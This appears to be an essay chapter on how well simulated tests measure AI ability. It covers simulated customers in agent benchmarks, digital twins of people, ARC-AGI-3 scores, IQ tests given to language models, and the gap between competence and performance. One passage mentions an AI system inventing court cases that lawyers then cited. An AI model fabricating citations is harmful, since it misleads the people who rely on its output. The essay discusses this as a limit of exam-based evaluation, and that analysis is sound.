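Single scores and profiles both depend on tests, and most tests of AI take place inside a computer. A model answers questions, plays a game or talks to a program that simulates a customer. Critics object that people learn from contact with the world and that simulation can't supply that contact. This objection combines three claims: that simulation cannot replace experiment, that acting in a simulated world is not real interaction, and that success in a simulated test does not carry over to real work. The claims need separate answers, because a drone that learned to race in a simulator could win real races even if simulation were useless for finding new drugs.

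### When computation can replace experiment

Kelly introduced the word "thinkism" in an essay on his website, The Technium. He was replying to a singularity advocate who had written that even humans could probably solve the hard technical problems if they had hundreds of years to think. Kelly's counterexamples were cancer and ageing. However intelligent a system is, it cannot work out how a cell ages just by reading published research, because nobody has collected all the necessary data. Collecting it means growing cells, which takes time.

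In his later essay on The Technium, Kelly gives two reasons why simulating the cells instead would not bring a superintelligence instant progress. A simulation runs faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out, and a complete simulation of a human body, molecule by molecule, would run more slowly than the body. Someone also has to check the simulation against reality, which takes five years if the real process does.

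A simulation can safely leave out details that don't affect the result. Astronomers can calculate in seconds when an eclipse will happen centuries from now, because they can ignore nearly everything about the Moon except its size and orbit. Kelly writes that everything real makes a difference to some extent, but the difference is often too small to notice. His argument is strongest for subjects where nobody knows beforehand which details can be ignored.

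Computation has replaced many experiments on proteins and nuclear weapons because it could draw on the results of earlier ones. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that could take months or years, and biologists now often look up a predicted shape instead of measuring it. AlphaFold 2 had learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies partly on simulation to check that its weapons still work, but the simulations draw on records of more than a thousand earlier explosions.

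In other fields, computation has not removed the need to wait for experiments. Physicists predicted the Higgs particle in 1964, but their theory did not give its mass, and they found it only in 2012 with a new collider. Medicine is slow for the reason Kelly gives. AI helped researchers choose the biological target for rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease, and design the molecule. They still had to test it in a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025. Larger trials have to follow. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, often because the body responds in ways nobody predicted.

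Unlike experimental science, mathematics needs no laboratory, so reasoning alone can be enough to solve a problem. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI (2026) credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks.

Higher intelligence can also shorten the wait by reducing the number of experiments needed. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which researchers spend four thinking and six waiting for results. If AI does the thinking instantly, the project still takes six years. If AI also chooses experiments so well that researchers need only a third of them, it takes two. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up discovery significantly and that simulations help scientists pick the most promising paths. A commenter under *Think Twice: A Response to Kevin Kelly on Thinkism* expects superintelligence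 to matter a great deal, but thinks the slowest parts of a civilisation, such as particle accelerators, will hold back the rest. The remaining disagreement is about how much time intelligence could save, which probably varies by field.

### Whether complex systems can be modelled

Kelly doubts that simulation is fast enough, while the philosophers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith doubt that some things can be adequately simulated at all. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they defend an argument from their earlier book, which is roughly as follows.

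1. A computer can only carry out a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Mathematicians can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. So no program can reproduce human intelligence, and AGI is impossible.

Their main argument for step 3 is that complex systems are not ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time for one case equals the average over all cases at one moment. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a gambler's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss multiply a gambler's money by 0.9. After 100 rounds, gamblers who started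 with $100 have about $13,000 on average, because a few become extremely rich, while a typical gambler has about 50 cents.

Machine learning normally relies on the data a system handles in use being the same kind as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing new kinds of situation, so good results on past data do not guarantee good results later.

This is not enough to establish step 3. Peters's gamble is not ergodic, yet a few lines of mathematics describe it completely, and a learner that worked out its rule could rely on that rule forever. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. That may be true, but then the difficulty comes from unknown or changing rules, not from the lack of ergodicity alone. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't make success impossible, since people have no guarantee that their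 past experience will suit their next problem either.

Weather forecasting is a hard case for the argument. Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and inanimate nature as complex, which would include the atmosphere. Forecasters cannot predict a particular day's weather much more than two weeks ahead, as we would expect if their models are only partial. Within that limit, forecasts have improved for decades, and since 2023 AI models trained on records of past weather have matched or beaten the best physics-based forecasts on many measures. Financial crashes fit the argument better. Traders react to forecasts, which changes what forecasters are trying to predict, and nobody predicts crashes reliably.

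Landgrebe and Smith agree that partial models can be useful. They also believe that the brain is a physical system and that it responds well to new situations without preparation, which is what they call intelligence. The brain does this without a complete model of the world, so a machine might not need one either. To rule that out, they have to assume that engineers must model human intelligence before they can build anything equally capable. Engineers did not have to model bird flight before they could build aircraft. Kelly points out that they took inspiration from flapping wings but built fixed wings with propellers.

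A common reply to Landgrebe and Smith draws on the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 proposal that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles. Both points are fair and show that Deutsch's principle offers no practical way to build a mind. Their third answer, that an exact copy of one brain would still not predict an open environment, is weaker, because the person with the original brain is intelligent without being able to predict it either.

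Landgrebe and Smith had made a narrower argument in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), that no mathematical model could capture how people behave in dialogue and that AGI would need such a model. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, which makes the claim harder to defend, though its supporters can still ask how closely these conversations resemble those between people.

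### Searle and Brooks on simulation

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that simulating a process is different from duplicating it. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he saw no more reason to think that a computer simulating understanding actually understands. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook for matching symbols. His answers convince people outside that he understands Chinese, even though he doesn't know what the symbols mean.

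Searle's critics reply that some activities are duplicated when a computer simulates them. A program that simulates a pocket calculator produces real sums, and a simulated chess player plays real chess. A calculation consists of getting from certain inputs to the right outputs by suitable steps, whatever material carries them out, whereas a storm consists of moving air and water, which a simulation doesn't produce. Searle would deny that the calculator program understands the numbers, but its sums are correct whether or not it does.

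Intelligence, as the ability to reach goals, is closer to calculation than to rain when the goal is a proof or a working program, because a simulation can produce an actual proof or program. It is less close when the goal is to repair a roof, because someone or something must still carry out the plan. Searle's argument matters more for whether machines have minds than for how to rank their abilities. He never denied that a program might behave as well as a person, so someone could accept his argument and still put a machine at the top of a scale based on performance.

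In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI researchers should build robots that sense and act in the real world instead of programs that reason about descriptions of it. Evolution took far longer to produce creatures that could move around and survive than to add human reasoning, which suggested to Brooks that the first was harder. He also argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot that keeps looking at a chair doesn't need to store an accurate description of it. He later warned that a simulated robot can miss real problems while solving ones that exist only in the simulation.

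Robots have since learned useful skills in simulation. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that Swift, a racing drone, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift had learned to fly in a simulator, so learning a physical skill does not always require contact with the real world. But Brooks had a point about the simulator, because the researchers had to correct it with recordings from real flights. They also warned that Swift could fail if conditions such as the lighting changed.

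Whether a simulated interaction counts as a real one depends on what the simulation is supposed to represent. An AI model that plays a computer game really plays it, because the game is just a program. A model that helps a simulated customer has a real conversation, but not with a real customer. A shop can learn about its own customers from the result only if they behave like the simulated one, and researchers can test whether they do.

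### How closely AI models imitate individual people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to simulate real individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model the full transcript of each interview, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to answer as that person would. Participants answered the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart, to show how consistent their own answers were, since a simulation shouldn't be expected to match them more closely than that.

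On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the agents chose the same answer as the person they simulated 69 per cent of the time. People repeated their own answers 81 per cent of the time, so the agents' relative accuracy was 85 per cent. Random guessing would match 27 per cent of the answers, and agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached a relative accuracy of 71 per cent. In games about sharing money, adding the interviews did not significantly reduce error compared with using those basic facts alone.

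Park and colleagues also repeated five published experiments. The same four findings replicated with the agents and with human participants, and the sizes of the effects in the two groups correlated at 0.98. That correlation depends heavily on one experiment, whose effect was about ten times as large as any other, and falls to about 0.75 without it. The effect was larger in the agents than in people in every experiment, and in one it was nine times as large. A researcher could therefore use the simulation to predict whether an effect was likely to exist, but not how big it was.

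Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test using digital twins, which are AI imitations of particular people, built from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 studies, many of them new, and compared their answers with their twins' answers on 164 outcomes. Unpublished studies could not have been in the model's training data, so it had fewer chances to repeat known results.

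| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is one minus the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, taken as a share of the range of possible answers. If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the accuracy is 5/6, or 0.83. A model can score well by giving everyone a typical answer. To tell people apart, a researcher needs the correlation, which measures whether the twins of people with higher answers also give higher answers. The correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

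The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both found that a model given a few facts about someone predicts that person's answers quite well, and that much more information improves the predictions modestly. Park and colleagues asked about general attitudes, which people often discuss when they tell their life story, while Peng and colleagues asked about less familiar things, such as hiring algorithms. A twin might therefore predict someone's politics fairly well but still predict poorly how that person would respond to something new.

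AI models are better at reproducing the average results of experiments than individual answers. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects from published psychology experiments, but only 46 to 63 per cent of the interaction effects. In an interaction effect, one factor's effect depends on another, as when praise helps beginners but not experts. GPT-4 also found significant effects in studies where people had shown none. Reproducing most known effects is less impressive if a simulation finds effects almost everywhere.

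*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) uses the phrase "validate-then-simulate" for the practice of checking that AI answers match some human data and then treating the AI as interchangeable with people. The practice is reasonable if the new study closely resembles the old ones. But researchers are usually most interested in new questions, where they have the least reason to expect the AI's answers to match people's.

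### Simulated customers in tests of AI agents

Developers use AI models in place of people when they test AI agents, which act on a user's behalf over several steps. In a popular test called τ-bench, the agent handles requests for an airline or an online shop, such as changing a flight, while another language model plays the customer. A program then checks whether the agent made exactly the right changes to the company's database.

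In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people on 165 of these tasks and kept the agent the same. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8 per cent with the most favourable ones.

Differences in the conversations may explain this. People wrote very short messages in 29 per cent of their turns, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15 per cent, compared with 49 per cent. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name. Simulators tended to supply the full name, email address and order number at once, so the agent did not have to ask. They were also less likely to complain when the agent made a mistake.

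More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also told one simulator how real people behave. Some features became more lifelike, but overall the simulator moved further from the human results. Changing the simulator therefore changes the test in ways that are difficult to control. *UserProxyBench* (2026) explains that when a simulated user reveals information too early, invents facts or stops too soon, the agent faces a different task from the intended one, even though the scoring rule stays the same.

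The automatic check was another source of error. People judged that 71 per cent of the conversations it marked as failures were successful, and that a third of those it marked as successes were failures or only partial successes. Their judgement is not always better than the check's, because customers may not know whether a company's database is correct, but the two measures clearly count different things as success.

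*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the same agent succeeded on 67 per cent of shopping tasks when one version of Claude played the customer and on 76 per cent when a later version did. The researchers also compared simulated customers with people on 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set these levels by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, so its average success rate in those runs was 50 per cent. When Americans played the customer, it was 45 per cent.

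The average difference is small, but the differences on some tasks are larger. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded with people 31 per cent of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent, it succeeded with people only 39 per cent of the time. Part of the first gap is probably chance, because an agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent on a task has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row. The agent would probably also have done better on these tasks in a new set of simulated runs.

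The agent succeeded in 51 per cent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results also matched the second group's results less closely. Chance does not explain these differences, and tests that use a simulated customer with only one style of speech cannot detect them.

### Learned models of the physical world

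A world model is a system's internal or learned model of how an environment responds to actions. Engineers used to write the rules of a simulator by hand, but more recent systems learn from video. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through and that stays consistent for a few minutes. If such models were accurate, robots and AI agents could practise in them cheaply and safely.

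AI-generated video can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. In 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues gave video models the beginning of real recordings, such as one object hitting another or a liquid being poured, and compared what the models generated with what happened next. A score of 100 per cent meant that a generated video matched the real one as closely as two real recordings of the same event match each other. The best model scored about 30 per cent, and how realistic a video looked had little to do with how well it followed physics. Video models have improved since then, so the score is out of date, but developers still cannot judge a world model by how realistic its output looks.

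A model can make accurate predictions without having found the underlying rules. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very well. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and looked for a formula that matched its predictions. If the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, the formula should have been that law, but it made no physical sense and changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

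The network had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for orbits. They are enough to predict where a planet will be, but sending a spacecraft between planets requires the force law, because the engines will put the craft on paths that no planet follows. A world model may therefore be accurate enough for one purpose and useless for another, and tests on familiar situations will not show the difference.

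Other AI systems write down rules for how their surroundings work, which people can read and check. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra expressed the workings of each unfamiliar game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

### Exploring unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether a system can learn the rules of a new environment by acting in it. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. On each turn, the player can press one of a few keys, click on a cell or undo the last move, although not every game allows all of these. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and kept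 only games that people could solve.

An AI system that needs more actions than a person to complete a level gets only part of the credit: (h/a)², where h is the person's number of actions and a is the system's. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. Later levels count for more towards the score. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests and 55 private ones for competitions.

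In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in another, called the Provider Adapter. The standard set-up lets the model carry notes it writes from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

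OpenAI had reported in July that these two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but Sol solved all six levels with the extra features. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's result came from the standard set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent against Sol's 7.8 per cent. That is still a very large improvement in a short time.

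Astra's score from the standard set-up is better for comparing it with other companies' models, because all of them get the same help. Its higher score is a better guide to what a customer could achieve with the same features switched on. Neither is the true score, but a scale that gives each model one number can use only one of them, and they differ by 37 points.

The scoring formula also combines two kinds of failure, using extra actions and not completing levels. A slow but reliable system could score 62.7 per cent by completing every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline. A system that matched the baseline exactly on some levels and failed the rest could get the same score.

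Astra's results are evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that tests with new, private and regularly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with what is absent from their training. The official games are private, and their designers rejected any that were too similar to existing games or to one another. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that each game is a small program with fixed rules, unlike human society. They might also suspect that developers trained their models on thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports signs of such training with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code, which nobody had given it.

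Every action in ARC-AGI-3 is a small experiment, so a system that needs few actions to learn the rules might also need few experiments in a laboratory. That would save some of the waiting that Kelly describes. But the games themselves involve no such waiting. They are turn-based, so nothing changes while the model thinks, and thinking does not count as an action. A bad move does little harm, and some games let the player undo it. ARC Prize itself does not claim that Astra is AGI.

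### From written answers to laboratory work

The best evidence on whether test scores carry over to practical work comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to do a series of biology tasks by hand. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025. By then, leading models had outscored specialists on written tests of laboratory problem-solving.

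About 5 per cent of the people with AI and 7 per cent of the others completed the core series of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. So few people in either group finished that the result does not rule out a moderate benefit from AI. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the trial was too small to show whether this was a real benefit. Nobody has yet tested the models of late 2026 in this way.

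Still, a model that scored high on a written test did not give its users a large practical advantage. A written question states the problem, but someone at a laboratory bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model and carry out the advice skillfully. The trial measured what a person and a model could do together, so part of the gap between test scores and practical benefit may come from people who asked poor questions or ignored good answers. A test of the model alone cannot detect any of these problems.

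### Ranking systems by simulated tests

A simulation does not have to be perfectly realistic to rank systems correctly. If simulated customers raised every agent's success rate by 14 points, the order of the agents would stay the same. The ranking changes when a simulation hides a weakness that some agents have and others don't. Take two imaginary agents and their success rates with two kinds of customer:

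| Agent | Patient customers | Impatient customers | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| B | 75% | 65% | 70% |

A test that uses only patient simulated customers could rank agent A above agent B, even though B would do better in a shop where half the real customers are impatient. Nobody knows how often this happens, because studies of simulated customers have mostly tested a single agent with different customers. To find out, researchers would have to test many agents with both simulated and real customers and compare the two rankings.

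Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that developers compare many agents in simulation, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. The same method would work for robots and laboratory assistants, although each real-world test would take longer.

Adding more simulated tests to an index would not solve the problem if they all leave out the same things. An ability that no test requires cannot affect the correlations between test scores, so a strong general factor across such tests could still fail to reflect the ability to deal with an impatient customer or a contaminated sample. Claims about how far one agent is ahead of another need even more checking than claims about which is ahead. Two agents might be ten points apart with simulated customers but two points apart with real ones, and a company deciding whether to pay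 twice as much for the better agent would need to know the gap with real customers.

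## Whether human tests and human words mislead about machines

Many of the tests that researchers now give to AI models are ones that psychologists designed for people. The psychologists tried the questions on people and used the results to decide what each score meant. A model's score on the same test may mean something else. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving a model such a test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead.

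### How one question can measure two abilities

In an old puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. His boat can carry only one of them at a time, and he can't leave the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. A person who has never seen the puzzle has to reason out the answer, but a language model has probably seen it many times in training and may give the answer from memory. The same correct answer can therefore reflect different abilities. One way to tell them apart is to change the puzzle. In 2024, when people asked how a farmer could cross with one sheep in a boat that had room for both, some leading models still added unnecessary trips.

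Measurement invariance rules out this kind of mismatch. It requires that two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of each possible score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues explain it with a simple equation for one question:

score = α + λξ + error.

Here ξ is the test-taker's ability, with 0 as the average. α is the expected score at average ability, and λ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. Suppose these are success rates on the river puzzle:

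| Group | Reasoning ability −1 | Reasoning ability 0 | Reasoning ability +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People new to the puzzle | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Models that have memorised it | 95% | 95% | 95% |

For people, α is 50 and λ is 30. For the models, α is 95 and λ is 0, because reasoning ability makes no difference to their success. Anyone who treated a model's 95 per cent as a human score would infer a reasoning ability of +1.5, even if the model's ability was −1.

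Sometimes only the intercept, α, differs between people and models. If every model got 20 extra points for a reason unrelated to ability, a gap between two models would still mean the same as an equal gap between two people, but a comparison between a model and a person would be wrong by 20 points.

Most checks of invariance between people and models have used questionnaires about personality and attitudes, not tests of ability, and the results are poor. *GYROval* (2026) describes a comparison by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models with about 22,500 people on 29 questionnaires. These questionnaires often include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one usually disagree with the other, so their scores on the two kinds of statement correlated at about −0.7 to −0.8. Models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too, so their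 scores correlated at +0.6 to +0.8. Habits of answering, such as agreeing with everything, accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variance in models and 9 to 16 per cent in people.

A personality test can make a model look more human than it is. If a model gives the same answer to every question, its answers to opposite statements cancel out and it gets a middling score on each trait, as Sühr and colleagues point out. Most people's averages are also near the middle.

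*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how difficult the same questions were for language models in English and in other languages. When translated, 48 per cent of the questions in a set of school mathematics problems became significantly harder or easier relative to the rest, as did 32 per cent of those in MMLU, a set of exam questions. The arithmetic in a word problem is the same in Swahili as in English, so part of the score must depend on something else. If translation alone can change what a question measures, researchers can't simply assume that it measures the same thing in a model and a person.

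Strict invariance is a demanding standard, and some human tests also fail it. *GYROval* mentions an index of political values that researchers use around the world, although it does not measure quite the same thing in every country. A comparison can still have value after a failed check, but anyone who treats a model's score as a human score needs other evidence that the two are comparable.

Benchmarks can also rank models well without being good measures of a human ability. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2019 study that rebuilt two well-known tests of image recognition. Many models' accuracy changed considerably on the new versions, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. However, rankings seem to stay this stable only if the models learned from the same data, and people and models never learn from the same data.

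### IQ tests given to language models

The average IQ score is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. In April 2025 the website Tracking AI reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 136 on a public puzzle test from Mensa Norway. On a similar test that had never been online, it scored about 116. The tests may differ in difficulty, but we would expect this gap if o3's training data included the public puzzles or discussions of them.

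In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues gave parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used adult IQ test, to six models from 2024. Clinical psychologists scored the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 145 for verbal comprehension, higher than 99.9 per cent of people. It got 81, around the 10th percentile, for perceptual reasoning, which includes completing visual patterns and spotting what is missing from a picture. The other five models were below the 1st percentile for perceptual reasoning.

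Few people have such a profile. Verbal and perceptual scores correlate at about 0.6 in people, so the expected perceptual score for someone with a verbal score of 145 is about 100 + 0.6 × 45 = 127. Scores vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of about 12 points, so a score of 81 is almost four standard deviations too low. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one in 15,000 people with that verbal score would score 81 or lower. A psychologist who used the human correlation to predict the model's perceptual score would have overestimated it by about 46 points.

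Several models reached the top score of 150 for working memory, but the test may have measured something different in them. A person has to remember digits that an examiner reads aloud, and most adults can hold about seven. A language model receives the digits as text and can refer back to them while it answers, so the task is closer to copying from a page. Hendrycks and colleagues used different tests and found that GPT-4's working memory was weak.

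Galatzer-Levy and colleagues then wrote harder tests and gave them to newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Progress was fast overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have about a 98 per cent chance of correctly answering a question that Gemini 1.5 Flash had an even chance of getting right. But the models improved much faster on algebra problems in words than on the same problems in pictures, and they improved slowly at identifying what was missing from an image. They also defined rare English words about as well as common ones, whereas in human vocabulary tests rare words separate strong test-takers from weak ones.

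The researchers suspect that the models' architecture caused the uneven results, but they accept that too little visual training data could also explain them. Their study measured what the models could do but didn't identify the causes, so it can't show whether the gap will last.

Professional exams have a similar problem. OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on exams for lawyers, and many people took them as a sign that it could do legal work. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom an American judge punished for citing court cases that an AI system had invented. A human who passes the bar exam rarely makes up cases, so nobody needed to test for that in the exam.

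Human tests can still be informative about models if researchers check that they work on models. For example, the combined results of the three tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted agreed well with benchmark scores. Attitude questionnaires have done less well. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on human tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in related tasks. According to Sühr and colleagues, the scores did not predict the behaviour.

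### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe typical human intelligence as "familiar", meaning similar to us, and artificial intelligence as "strange". A system is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms, so a chatbot could be outwardly familiar in conversation but inwardly strange. They admit that the terms are anthropocentric and that someone has to decide who counts as "us", but they prefer these terms to a scale that presents human strengths as an objective standard.

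They use the distinction to reinterpret adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an AI system. A change too small for people to notice can make an image classifier label an orange as a power drill. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that these systems never learned what an orange is.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found evidence for another explanation. They slightly altered pictures so that a classifier mislabelled them, for example by taking a dog for a cat. They then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. To a person, the training set was full of mislabelled dogs, yet the new classifier did well on ordinary photographs. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that help distinguish cats from dogs, although people don't use them.

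Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that an odd failure does not disprove broad ability. A creature that saw through optical illusions might find it ridiculous that people fall for them, but nobody treats these errors as evidence against human intelligence. Likewise, they argue that a high IQ score, which correlates with other abilities in people, does not prove that an AI model with the same score has those abilities.

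Their explanation of the critics' mistake is less convincing. They suspect that the critics assume a single scale, on which one absurd error would place a system far below people. But a single scale allows for occasional errors. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model five units above a question's difficulty, with a slope of 1, still fails it about 0.7 per cent of the time. A single scale is worse at accounting for common, predictable errors, such as failing nearly every question of an easy type while passing hard questions of other types. A whole category of strange mistakes is therefore strong evidence that a system's abilities are uneven, although one such mistake is only weak evidence about its general ability. Even a rare mistake may matter a great deal in practice, for instance if a self-driving car makes it.

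### Performance and competence

A system may also fail a test of an ability it has. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests they expect objects to fall. Their poor hand control had hidden this expectation.

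A fair test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees don't have the right vocal tract for speaking English, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, so his vocal tract was not the only obstacle to his learning a human language.

Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, each with an example from image recognition:

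- Give the machine human limits. People miss many adversarial changes because their eyes are not sharp enough. When researchers made classifiers view pictures through a simulated retina, the changes needed to turn a cat into a "dog" became visible, and people who saw the pictures briefly also tended to say "dog".
- Give people the machine's limits. Some classifiers label a pattern of meaningless stripes as a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose from such a list, they picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict.
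- Give each a suitable version of the task. People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a certain point, when their accuracy suddenly drops. Classifiers seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches that suited the machines, their accuracy dropped suddenly too.

Firestone thought that one difference between people and machines would survive all such adjustments. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. In 2021, however, Christina Funke and colleagues trained another standard type of network to do this accurately. So even a fair test of several networks can be a poor guide to what networks of that kind can learn.

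Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers usually apply Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to language models in only one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a model with a good score lacks the competence being tested, but they are slow to suspect that a model with a bad score has it. The paper describes two forms of anthropocentric bias, which roughly means holding models to human standards without a good reason.

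They call the first "auxiliary oversight", which means ignoring causes of failure other than a lack of the ability being tested. If a researcher asks a small language model which of two sentences is better English, it may answer badly, but it often gives a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied". The question also tested the ability to talk about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with tests of whether a model can keep track of someone's false belief. A model may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right ending a higher probability.

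The conditions of a test may also favour people. In one study, people beat language models at handling long sentences with clauses inside other clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

Limited computation can also hide an ability. One experimental model can process a problem repeatedly before it answers. Researchers gave it a sentence about glow sticks in jars, in which someone "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few passes, its leading answer was "jars". After more passes, with no other change to the model, its leading answer was "glow sticks", which is correct.

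Millière and Rathkopf call the other bias "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method must be inferior if people don't use it. They judge a method by how general it is. They would credit a model with real competence if it added numbers by an unfamiliar method that worked for any two numbers, but not if it looked up memorised sums, because it would then fail on new ones.

This approach could let someone excuse any failure by blaming the test, so such excuses should be testable. For example, models that solved ordinary letter puzzles did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly. Researchers can test this explanation by giving models a tool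 for counting and checking whether they then solve the puzzles.

The distinction between performance and competence raises the question of which one a single scale should rank. A customer who can use a model only as its developer sells it cares about performance. A forecaster may care more about competence, because the developer could remove an obstacle to performance next month. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much removing such an obstacle can change a result.

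### Human names for parts of machines

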